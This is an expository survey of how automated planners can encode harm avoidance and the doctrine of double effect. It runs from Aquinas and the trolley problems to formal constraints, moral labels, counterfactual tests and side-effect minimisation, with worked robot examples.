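# Encoding harm avoidance and the doctrine of double effect in automated planning

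## Planning, moral constraints and the doctrine of double effect

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a starting situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Engineers have used planners in freight logistics, on NASA missions and in video games. Once a planner directs a household robot or a vehicle, some of its plans can hurt people, and a small body of research addresses how to separate the acceptable plans from the unacceptable ones. Much of that work draws on the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of moral theology. Roughly, it holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same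 harm as a means to the same good.

### What a planner takes in and returns

Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, explain the basic model with a person who has to leave a locked house and take the keys. We can adapt the example by replacing the person with a robot and adding a man asleep on the floor between the robot and the key shelf.

The model now has four state variables: the robot's location, the keys' location, whether the door is locked, and the man's condition. A fact assigns a value to a variable, such as door=locked, and a state is a set of facts, one for each variable. The initial state is robot=inside, keys=shelf, door=locked, man=unhurt. The goal is robot=outside and keys=held. Each action has a precondition (what must hold before the robot can execute it), an effect (what it changes) and a cost, measured here in seconds.

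| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch keys, going round the man | robot=inside, keys=shelf | keys=held | 30 |
| Fetch keys, driving over the man | robot=inside, keys=shelf | keys=held, man=injured | 10 |
| Unlock door | keys=held, door=locked | door=unlocked | 5 |
| Leave | robot=inside, door=unlocked | robot=outside | 5 |

Any variable that an effect leaves out keeps its old value. Two plans reach the goal without wasted steps. One is to fetch the keys by the long way, unlock and leave, which takes 40 seconds. The other is the same except that it uses the short way, and it takes 20 seconds. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* (2024) defines a plan as optimal when no other plan has a lower cost. A "satisficing" planner looks only for a plan that works, whatever its cost.

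The planner can use only what the modeller wrote down. In Aiello and Georgievski's compact version of the example, the exit action has a single precondition, that the agent is inside. A planner working from exactly that description could omit the unlocking step and return a plan in which the agent walks out through a locked door.

Three notations recur in the literature. Fikes and Nilsson introduced STRIPS in *STRIPS* (1971), along with a problem-solving program of the same name. The term now usually means a format in which each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) still treats this format as a standard model. SAS+ describes the world with variables that can have more than two values, as in the table above. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language of 1998, is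 the common language for writing planning problems. In its basic form, it treats any fact left out of the description as false, a convention that *Encoding Compositionality in Classical Planning Solutions* (2021) sums up as "all absent information is negative information".

Classical planning simplifies the problem by assuming that the planner knows the initial state completely, every action has exactly one outcome, a plan either meets the goal or fails, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. The last assumption rules out a runaway trolley, which moves whether or not anyone acts, so modeling one requires adding events outside the agent's control.

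### Harm outside the goal and the costs

In the errand above, an optimal planner returns the plan that injures the man. A goal state is any state that contains the goal facts, so the state with robot=outside, keys=held and man=injured qualifies, as does the state in which the man is unhurt. Cost is measured in seconds. The injury therefore affects neither the goal test nor the plan's cost, and the planner chooses the harmful plan because it is 20 seconds faster. A satisficing planner might return either plan, depending on which one its search reached first.

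The problem is worse if the modeller left the man out of the model. The two ways of fetching the keys then have identical effects in the model, and even inspecting the plan's final state would reveal no injury.

Adding man=unhurt to the goal works here because a harmless plan exists. When every available course of action ends in some harm, a goal that forbids all harm has no solution, so the planner reports failure and the harm still happens. There can also be too many actions for people to vet by hand. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of a single "load" action in a transport problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. The modeller therefore needs a general rule about which harms a plan may include and under what conditions. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel observe that research on classical planning had mostly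 focused on finding satisficing or optimal plans. They consider several rules from moral philosophy, the most elaborate of which is double effect.

### From self-defence to four conditions

Accounts of the doctrine usually start with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and the article of his *Summa Theologica* titled *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* Augustine had held that one may not kill another man to avoid being killed, unless as a soldier or public official. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. Self-defense may both save the defender's life and kill the attacker, and the intended effect determines the act's moral character. He adds that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully, even with a good intention.

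Scholars disagree about whether this is already the modern doctrine. In 1937 the Jesuit Vicente Alonso argued that by "intend" Aquinas meant aiming at something as an ultimate end, so the defender may will the attacker's death as a means. Mangan replies in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* that, in the same passage, Aquinas lets public officials intend to kill provided they refer the killing to the common good. Such a killing is a means, so "intend" must cover means too, and the private defender may not will the death as an end or as a means. The argument is good, though Mangan grants that the text is not entirely clear.

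Mangan's own statement of the principle, from 1949, became one of the standard ones. A person may perform an action with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

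The robot's short route fails only the fourth condition. Fetching keys is morally indifferent, the goal contains no injury, and the injury does not help the robot get the keys, but saving 20 seconds does not justify running a man over. A harm is therefore not excused just because it is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists the opposite view as a common misreading, and adds that plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimize the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The robot had such an alternative, which would have taken 20 seconds longer.

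The fourth condition, which requires a sufficiently grave reason, is the vaguest. Critics say the doctrine's verdicts really depend on whatever principle is used to decide which reasons are grave enough. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks it is a mistake to read the condition as lives saved minus lives lost, and that trolley stories encourage this reading by making everyone on the tracks a stranger. If the one person is your eight-year-old daughter and the five are escaped murderers, the number of lives is no longer enough to decide the case. Anyone who writes the condition into a program will be more tempted than most to reduce it to that number.

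### The tram, the switch and the footbridge

The trolley cases come from an essay on abortion, Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot defined the doctrine as the thesis that one may sometimes bring about as a foreseen consequence (by "oblique intention") what one may not aim at directly. She illustrated its appeal with two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and he can satisfy them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Although both choices trade one life for five, most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody.

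Double effect explains the difference between the driver and the judge, since only the judge's plan depends on a death. The driver's plan still succeeds if the man on the side track clings to the tunnel wall and survives. If the innocent man survives the hanging, the judge has to make sure he dies some other way.

Foot nevertheless rejected the explanation, with a strong counterexample. Hospital staff can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death does not help save the five, so it is a side effect, and the numbers are the same as in the tram case. Yet making the gas seems plainly wrong. Foot proposed that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does and should injure as few as possible, whereas the judge and the hospital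 would injure one person to help others. By 1985 she thought she had been wrong to treat the distinction between direct and oblique intention as irrelevant.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changed Foot's case so that the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In this switch case, a bystander who does nothing lets five people die but injures no one, so on Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he may throw it.

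In the footbridge case, a trolley is heading for five workmen and you are standing on a bridge above the track. Only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley, and the only one within reach is a fat man leaning over the railing. If you pushed him onto the track, his body would stop the trolley, but he would die. Everybody Thomson asked said that you may not push him.

Both cases weigh one life against five, so something else must account for the difference. Thomson considered whether you could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before you acted. You could at the switch, since an empty side track serves just as well, but not on the bridge. This test puts the doctrine's third condition in a form that a computer could check, and Lindner and colleagues later built a related counterfactual test for plans.

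Thomson did not rest her case on the doctrine of double effect, because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five and only the body of the one man keeps the trolley from reaching them. He is then as necessary to saving the five as the man on the bridge, but she still thought the bystander may turn the trolley. She argued that the bystander redirects an existing threat without violating anyone's rights in the process, whereas pushing a man off a bridge itself violates his rights. In 2008 she changed her mind about the plain switch case, concluding that the bystander may not throw the switch. A program that permits the switch and forbids the push matches common intuitions, which is some evidence in its favour, but philosophers have not settled whether those intuitions are correct.

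### Does intention bear on permissibility?

The trolley cases involve a deeper dispute about whether an agent's intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, illustrates it with two bomber pilots. Each drops the same bombs on the same military facility, destroys the children's hospital next door and helps to win a just war. The tactical bomber intends to destroy the facility and foresees the children's deaths as a side effect. The terror bomber intends to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and bombs the facility because that makes the biggest explosion. According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly, but the terror bomber is not.

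Thomson found this absurd as advice, because a pilot who asks whether he may drop the bombs should not have to be told to look inward and find out what he would be intending. T. M. Scanlon, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, agrees and tries to explain why the doctrine appeals to us anyway. He distinguishes two uses of a moral principle. Before the act, it guides the decision, which depends on whether the facts justify an exception to, say, the rule against killing. Afterwards, we can use it to criticise how the agent decided, and there intention matters a great deal. On this view, the terror bomber reasons monstrously, but his intention is not what would make the raid wrong. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) called the doctrine's appeal "illusory".

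McMahan replies that the objection gets the order of events wrong, because someone anxious to act rightly usually decides what is permissible before forming an intention, and so has no intention yet to examine. The terror bomber already has a reason to drop the bombs, and he can sensibly ask whether he may drop them for that reason. Both sides agree that this reason cannot justify killing children. Moschella adds a positive argument from the natural law tradition that every choice neglects something of value, so nobody can avoid every harmful side effect, and an absolute prohibition that people can obey must therefore concern what they choose. Karol Wołk objects that Scanlon attacks only a strict version of the doctrine, on which intention alone determines whether an act is permissible.

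McMahan, writing as a defender of the doctrine, thinks it has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. The dispute persists in a different form when the agent is a program. Nobody has to look inward to find the goal, because it is written in the problem description, but a formal double-effect test still takes that goal as an input. Two planners with the same bombs, one with the goal facility=destroyed and the other with the goal enemy=terrorised, can return identical plans, of which one passes the test and the other fails. If Scanlon is right, such a test assesses the reasoning behind a plan and may misjudge whether it is permissible to carry out.

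### Judging a whole plan

Philosophers usually ask about a single act, such as throwing a switch or dropping a bomb, but a planner returns a sequence of actions. Lindner and colleagues argue that judging each step in isolation gives the wrong answers. Their example is utilitarian reasoning, which ranks outcomes by their total good. Applied to each step separately, it would forbid any action that temporarily makes things worse, even if a much better outcome depends on it.

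In an invented example, a house has a leaking gas valve, which the modeller scores at −10, and a cold house scores −1. The robot can replace the valve only with the heating off. Switching the heating off lowers the total from −10 to −11, replacing the valve raises it to −1, and switching the heating back on raises it to 0. If the rule forbids every step that lowers the score, the robot can't switch the heating off, and the gas keeps leaking. The repair is allowed under a rule that compares the plan's final score with its initial score.

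Fixed scores for individual actions can also miss harm, because an action's effects can depend on the actions before it. Pouring either bleach or an acidic cleaner into an empty bucket is harmless, but a plan that pours in both produces poisonous gas.

Judging a plan only by its final state can miss harms that end before the plan does. For principles that judge by consequences, Lindner and colleagues define a plan's moral value as the sum of the values of the facts in its final state. This sum leaves out the cold hour during the repair, because no fact in the final state records it. It would also leave out an injury that healed before the plan finished, unless the modeller added a fact to record that the injury had happened.

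Applying the doctrine of double effect requires evaluating both individual actions and the plan as a whole. The first condition applies to each action separately, and an action that is wrong in itself stays wrong however well the plan turns out. The third condition depends on whether a harm is a means or a side effect, which can't be determined from the action alone. If a robot shuts a fire door with someone on the far side, that person's death is a means only if the rest of the plan relies on it to reach the goal.

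## Writing harm and death into a planning model

A program can test whether a death is a means or a side effect only if somebody has written the death into the model. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to do this for harm in general. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape.

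Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every possible state, but decided against it because a planner that looks for the best-scoring plan may have to examine every possible plan. They wanted a planner that could stop at the first plan that reached the goal and broke no rule, so they represented harm as two kinds of constraint.

### Constraints on what a plan may disturb

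The first kind, dont-disturb, takes a logical sentence and rules out any action that would make it false. In the disk example, the sentence is "f is on tape or f is still a file", where f can be anything on the disk. Deleting a file that has a tape copy is allowed because the first half stays true, but deleting a file without a copy makes both halves false and breaks the constraint.

Formally, let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every choice of f, C holds in Wⱼ whenever it held in W₀.

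Because of that last condition, only new violations count. Suppose C requires all files belonging to the user Gore to be protected from readers. The agent must not make any of them readable, but if one was readable before the agent started, the agent may leave it that way. Ordinary constraints, which require a sentence to be true over some period, can contradict one another, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether they do. Dont-disturb constraints cannot contradict one another, because a plan that changes nothing satisfies all of them.

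However, a dont-disturb constraint does not protect against a harm already present in the initial state. If a patient arrives with a dislocated shoulder, a robot may reset it and then dislocate it again without violating dont-disturb(shoulder=sound). The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues rejects that plan, because leaving out the second action would have avoided the harm.

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time. Before adding one, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Suppose it is considering deleting paper.tex to free some space. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, which breaks the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

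1. Disavow: if the effect was already true in the initial state, the action changes nothing and the planner can add it. This fails here because paper.tex exists.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can add the action along with a new subgoal, which is to make that condition false when the action takes place. This also fails, because deletion removes the file unconditionally.
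3. Evade: the planner can make sure that the constraint still holds after the action. Here it would archive paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
4. Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to free space.

The choice is therefore between archiving the file and keeping it. Checking each action takes little time, which grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. It is harder to predict how the checks affect the whole search, because refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore but can also make the search much longer or keep it from ending.

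The second kind of constraint, restore, applies only to the final state. An agent under restore(compressed(f)) may uncompress a file to print it, as long as it compresses the file again. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. The agent must therefore refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files that have no backup, but it should carry out an order even if it can do so only by leaving one file uncompressed.

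The planner follows this ranking in two phases. It first finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring tidiness. It then adds a cleanup goal for each mess the plan makes, and drops any cleanup goal it cannot reach. This can go wrong if two actions would both achieve the goal and the first phase picks the one whose mess is permanent. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem, partly, they say, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Killing someone is not reversible, so a modeller would have to use dont-disturb constraints to rule out deaths.

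The dont-disturb constraint is all-or-nothing. If a modeller extended Weld and Etzioni's framework to include the runaway trolley and protected every life with dont-disturb, both pulling the lever and leaving it alone would violate the constraint. The planner would reject both options without comparing the number of deaths, five in one case and one in the other. Weld and Etzioni listed trade-offs among their open questions.

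### Moral labels on actions and facts

Lindner and colleagues use numbers instead. Their utility function attaches a moral label to each of the agent's actions and to each fact, negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The label can be any real number, so one harm can count as worse than another. Their models also contain exogenous events, which happen at fixed times without the agent doing anything. An event carries no label of its own, although the facts it brings about do. The two trolley cases look like this:

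| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | man=alive, men=alive, tram=start, lever=right | man=onBridge, men=alive |
| Goal | men=alive | men=alive |
| Agent's action | pull: the lever moves to the other side | push (requires man=onBridge): man=deadOnTrack |
| Exogenous event | advance, at times 1 and 2: the tram moves to the track the lever selects, then kills whoever is there | advance, at time 1: if man=onBridge, then men=dead |
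| Label of the action | pull: 0 | push: −1 |
| Labels for the one man | alive: +1, dead: −1 | onBridge: +1, deadOnTrack: −1 |
| Labels for the five men | alive: +5, dead: −5 | alive: +5, dead: −5 |
| Other labels | every position of the lever and the tram: 0 | none |

The five men are on the right-hand track and the one man is on the left. If the agent pulls the lever at time 0, the final state contains man=dead and men=alive, and the labels add up to −1 + 5 = 4. If it does nothing, they add up to 1 − 5 = −4. The footbridge model gives exactly the same totals, 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing. (Survival scores above zero in both models, a choice that matters later for the double-effect test.)

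The labels on facts therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The models differ in the label of the agent's action and in what the event depends on. In the switch model, what happens to the five doesn't depend on whether the one man dies, but in the footbridge model, the event kills the five only if the man is still on the bridge. The footbridge model is also coarser, because the single value deadOnTrack means both that the man is dead and that his body is on the track, so no state has him lying on the track alive.

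Lindner and colleagues deliberately do not require an action's label to match the labels of its effects, because in deontological ethics an act can be right or wrong in itself, whatever it leads to. Pushing and its effect are both labelled −1, but a modeller could label a comforting lie −1 even if its only effect is patient=calm, labelled +1. A surgeon's incision could be labelled 0 although the wound it leaves is labelled −1.

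The drawback of this freedom is that the modeller assumes the −1 on push rather than calculating it. A rule that forbids any plan containing a negatively labelled action will forbid pushing and allow pulling only because the modeller assigned −1 to push and 0 to pull.

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, avoid that assumption by attaching weights only to propositions. Each agent sets a minimum weight for each of its values, such as privacy or law enforcement, and accepts a proposition only if it reaches the minimum on every value. In their example, an agent with minimums of 1 and 2 rejects a proposition that scores 2 and 1 but accepts one that scores 2 and 2. A surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on the other, whereas in Lindner and colleagues' sum five survivors outweigh one death. Wyner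 and colleagues describe their system as a form of consequentialism, and it has no way to mark an act as wrong independently of the state it produces.

### Harms that heal before the plan ends

A sum over the final state misses any harm that the plan itself undoes. Suppose a care robot has to move a patient to another bed. A quick lift dislocates the patient's shoulder, which the robot can then reset. A slow lift does no damage. The modeller gives patient=moved the label +1, shoulder=dislocated −3 and shoulder=sound 0. Both plans end with the patient moved and the shoulder sound, so both score 1.

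Weld and Etzioni's two primitives already capture the difference. The quick lift followed by the reset satisfies restore(shoulder=sound), which applies only to the final state, but violates dont-disturb(shoulder=sound), because shoulder=sound is false after the first action.

The modeller can get the stricter result from Lindner and colleagues' sum by adding a permanent marker fact, everDislocated=yes, with the label −3. The quick lift makes this fact true, and no action makes it false again. The quick plan then scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the slow plan still scores 1. The method works only if every action and event that can dislocate a shoulder also sets the marker. Because the marker is only yes or no, three dislocations score the same as one.

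A counter can record repeated harms. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, use one in a benchmark for robot planning called DESPITE. The counter starts at 0 and goes up when the robot performs an action in circumstances that make it dangerous. For example, putting a knife on a table raises the counter only if a child is near the table. A plan counts as safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter at 0. The formalism also allows actions that lower the counter, such as cleaning up a spill. A modeller who includes them is again judging plans by their final state, because a robot that spills something and then mops it up can end with the counter at 0.

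Temporal logic can do the same without extra facts. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) expresses an agent's values in linear temporal logic, where a formula can describe a whole sequence of states. The formula Gφ means φ holds in every state, and Fφ means it holds in at least one. G(shoulder=sound) is therefore false for the quick lift even if the robot resets the shoulder afterwards. Unlike dont-disturb, it is also false for every plan if the patient arrives with a dislocated shoulder, so it doesn't help the planner choose between them.

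Their main example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. The robot's ranked values include G(not dangerous) and G(not annoyed). No action deletes the markers "delayed", "annoyed" and "dangerous", so checking the final state would show just as well whether the robot had kept to these two values. Temporal logic is more useful for rules about order and timing, such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

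Many safety rules require only that some condition never hold. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents search techniques for this simpler case. The planner learns during the search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than both rewriting the condition into the planning problem and simply discarding the states in which it holds.

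### Changes that nobody listed

All of these encodings work only if someone has thought of the harm in advance. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues looked for ways to handle goals that leave things out. They define a side effect as any change to the state that the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This is broader than the sense used in double effect, so "unlisted change" is a less confusing name. For example, the death of the man on the footbridge is a means to saving the five, but it counts as a side effect here because the goal mentions only the five.

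The simplest proposal is to choose the plan with the fewest unlisted changes, counting each changed variable once. For the robot that has to fetch keys and leave a house, the route around the sleeping man makes one unlisted change, the unlocked door. The route over him makes two, the door and his injury. The planner therefore avoids him, even though nobody specified that injuries are bad.

In a more complicated house, the planner could choose to injure the man. If the safe route also left two gates open, it would make three unlisted changes, while the route over him would make two, so the planner would take the route over him. Klassen and colleagues note that a modeller can give some changes more weight than others, but somebody then has to decide which changes matter.

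Klassen and colleagues prefer to judge a plan by its effects on others who share the environment. In their test case, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and cleaning the right ones leaves only one goal blocked. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by its original path, so the researchers also define a stricter measure that counts the existing plans a robot disrupts.

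The experiment shows that a raw count of changes can be a poor measure of harm. Standard planning produced 17 unlisted changes and blocked all three goals. Minimizing the changes reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Minimizing the number of blocked goals left only one blocked, but planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

Klassen and colleagues use an ordinary cost-minimizing planner rather than a new kind, and add bookkeeping actions to the problem that become available once the robot has reached its goal. To minimize changes, they make the planner check every fact that the goal doesn't specify, at a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The planner will then find the plan that changes the fewest of these facts. To minimize blocked goals, the modified problem copies the state at the end of the robot's plan, lets each of the other agents try to reach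 its goal from there, and adds a cost for each failure.

Counting blocked goals would also detect a death if the model included one, since a dead beaver can't reach the tree or the wood. It would miss a painful injury that left the beaver able to walk. Someone also has to list the goals that others might have, and Klassen and colleagues wrote their list by hand.

In these modified problems the robot's real actions cost nothing, so the planner would choose a detour of any length to avoid a single change. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, add the cost of the actions back in. They measure a plan's disruption by the number of facts that differ between the initial and final states, including those the goal requires to change. In one example, a truck starts at C and must deliver two packages. Two plans do this at equal cost. One leaves the truck at A,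 for a disruption of 6, and the other returns it to C, for a disruption of 4. Each object that ends up somewhere new counts twice, because one location fact becomes false and another becomes true. The planner minimizes the cost of the actions plus the disruption multiplied by a chosen weight.

Pozanco and colleagues calculate the disruption in two ways. The "lazy" version counts net changes at the end of the plan. The "eager" version counts the changes from each action as the planner adds it. In a small example, facts A and B are true at the start. The first action deletes both and adds C. The second deletes A again, restores B and adds D. The lazy count is 3, because A has gone and C and D are new. The eager count is 5, because it includes A twice and also the temporary loss of B. Pozanco and colleagues treat the extra 2 as an error, which is fair if only the final state matters. If B were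 "shoulder sound", a modeller would want to count its temporary loss, but counting A twice would still be a mistake.

The eager version is also far easier to compute. On 1,847 benchmark problems, a planner that considered only action costs solved 948. With the eager count it solved between 863 and 893, depending on the weight, and with the lazy count between 123 and 138. In most of the solved problems, the lowest-cost plan was no more disruptive than the plan that took disruption into account. In one satellite problem, however, the lowest-cost plan cost 9 and made 8 changes, while another cost 12 and made only 3. All changes count equally, and Pozanco and colleagues leave weights for individual facts to future work.

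### Harms the model has no word for

None of this helps if the model lacks the relevant fact. A planner can count a broken vase as a change only if some fact in the model distinguishes broken vases from whole ones. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe six ways in which people end up giving a planner an incomplete goal:

- They do not realise that the side effect could happen.
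- They misunderstand what a fact in the model refers to, such as how little an object must be to count as "small".
- They do not know all the facts that the model contains.
- The model has no vocabulary for the side effect.
- The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible.
- They expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

Minimizing changes can help with the first, the third and the last, but only if the model can represent the harm and predicts it correctly. In hand-built models, the same people usually wrote the facts and the goal, so the goal tended to cover whatever the model could express. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect this to change as programs learn models from data, because people will know less about what such a model contains and incomplete goals will become more likely. But a general-purpose learned model may also have a much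 larger vocabulary, and so represent harms that its users never thought of. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise recommend learning more of an action's effects than any one task requires. They also recommend building safety benchmarks for planners, since the standard competition problems assume that the goal is complete.

A planning model may also lack the vocabulary to describe non-physical effects. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, extend the idea of side effects to unintended changes in what others know or believe. For example, if a robot moves someone's medicine while tidying, the owner may have a false belief about where it is. A model that records only the positions of objects cannot represent that belief.

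A language model used as a planner might supply the missing knowledge itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving 23 language models, available in late 2025, a formal description that included facts such as a child being near the table but left out the rules about which actions were dangerous. The best planner failed to find a working plan on only 0.4% of 1,044 hard tasks, yet it produced dangerous plans on more than 28%. The safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, still triggered a danger in nearly one in five of its working plans. Zhang and colleagues also gave seven models the full set of 12,279 tasks, and unsafe plans were most common when the danger was to surrounding objects or the environment. At least one model produced an unsafe plan on 74.1% of those tasks, compared with 65.2% of tasks that put a human at risk.

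## Testing whether a plan causes a harm

If a plan's final state includes a death, the plan may have caused it, or it may have been going to happen whatever the robot did. Moral labels cannot distinguish the two cases, because man=dead is labelled −1 in both. Lindner and colleagues use a counterfactual test, in which the program leaves out some of the plan's actions, runs the rest, and checks whether the harm is still present in the final state.

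### Leaving actions out

The program leaves an action out by replacing it with an empty action, which has no precondition and no effect. Exogenous events such as the trolley's movements still happen at their usual times. Without the original action, the preconditions of later actions may not be met, and under the ordinary rules of planning a sequence with an impossible step is not a plan. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a rule for these trial runs that the program skips any action whose precondition fails.

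In one example, a robot drives over a sleeping man to fetch the keys, unlocks the door and leaves. If the program leaves out the fetching, it must also skip unlocking the door, because the robot has no keys, and leaving, because the door is still locked. The trial run ends with the robot indoors and the man unhurt. The errand has failed, but the test concerns only the injury, which the robot could have avoided by doing less.

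The do-no-harm principle generalises this. Let π be a plan with final state sₙ, and let u(f) be the moral label of a fact f. The plan π is permissible if and only if every fact f that holds in sₙ and has u(f) < 0 also holds in the final state of every plan formed by replacing a subset of π's actions with empty ones.

In the switch case, the plan ⟨pull⟩ ends with man=dead, labelled −1. If its only action is left out, the lever stays on the right, the tram kills the five at time 2, and the one man lives. Since man=dead no longer occurs, pulling is impermissible. The five deaths in this trial run make no difference, because the principle applies only to harms in the original plan's final state. Doing nothing ends with men=dead, but the empty plan has no action to leave out, so it is permissible in this and every other problem. Pushing the man off the footbridge is impermissible for the same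 reason as pulling the lever.

The skipping rule makes the verdict depend on how the modeller writes the actions. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built a planner that searches for do-no-harm plans and tried it on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates around a grid. In one example, one of two crates starts on a railway track, and the player has to push either crate onto a goal square. The plan is to move right twice and push the other crate upwards. The player never touches the crate on the track, and a train hits it.

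If each action specifies its squares, as in "move right from column 1 to column 2", leaving out the first move makes the other two actions impossible. The train still crashes in every trial run, so the plan passes. If the action is just "move right", leaving out the first move puts the player one column short, directly below the crate on the track. The push then clears the track and the train gets through, so the original plan fails. Benninger treats the second verdict as correct. That is debatable, since the crate was there before the player moved, and the plan fails only because a shortened version happens to save the train.

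### Why the test needs every subset

Suppose a robot's plan includes opening two valves, either of which would let in enough water to drown a man asleep in the cellar. He survives if both actions are removed from the plan but still drowns if only one is, so a test that removes one action at a time would not identify either as a cause of his death.

Comparing the plan with doing nothing would not be enough either. A robot could reset a patient's dislocated shoulder and then dislocate it again, and the comparison would not reveal the harm, because the shoulder would also end up dislocated if the robot did nothing.

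In general, the program has to check every combination of actions. Each action can be either kept or removed, so every extra action doubles the number of combinations. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 combinations, one with 20 has more than a million, and one with 30 has more than a billion.

### When inaction also counts

Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter rule, the Asimovian principle, based on the part of Asimov's law about harm through inaction. A plan is permissible only if, for each negatively labelled fact in its final state, no alternative plan would have avoided that fact. The alternative can use actions not in the original plan and need not reach the goal.

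The table compares both rules with the utilitarian principle, which permits a plan only if no reachable state has a higher total of moral labels.

| Option | Harm in the final state | Do-no-harm | Asimovian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | man=dead | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Leave the lever alone | men=dead | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
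| Push the man | man=deadOnTrack | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Leave the man alone | men=dead | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

The Asimovian principle permits no option in either case. It forbids pulling because doing nothing would have saved the one man, and it forbids doing nothing because pulling would have saved the five. A dont-disturb constraint on every life would also forbid both options, and neither rule takes the number of deaths into account.

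Every plan that passes the Asimovian principle also passes do-no-harm, since leaving out actions is one way of choosing an alternative. Some plans pass only do-no-harm, because it never rules out inaction. Many theories of causation treat action and inaction alike. They represent "does not pull" as a value of a variable, just like "pulls", so an omission can be a cause. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows how close this brings causing a harm to failing to prevent it. The paper translates a causal model into a game between agents and proves that a group's choice of actions causes an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes.

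### A harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose a man is lying on the track and a trolley would kill him at time 1, but a robot shoots him dead at time 0. The final state contains man=dead. If the program leaves out the shot, the trolley kills him and the final state still contains man=dead. No trial run avoids the harm, so the do-no-harm principle permits the shooting.

The Asimovian principle also permits the shooting if the robot had no way of saving him. If the robot could have dragged him off the track, the principle forbids both the shooting and leaving him there, and does not rank one below the other.

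Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause brings about an outcome before another can. Checking more subsets does not help, because the program removes only the agent's own actions and the trolley is an exogenous event. In the cellar example, if a burst pipe had replaced one of the two valves, opening the remaining valve would have passed the test.

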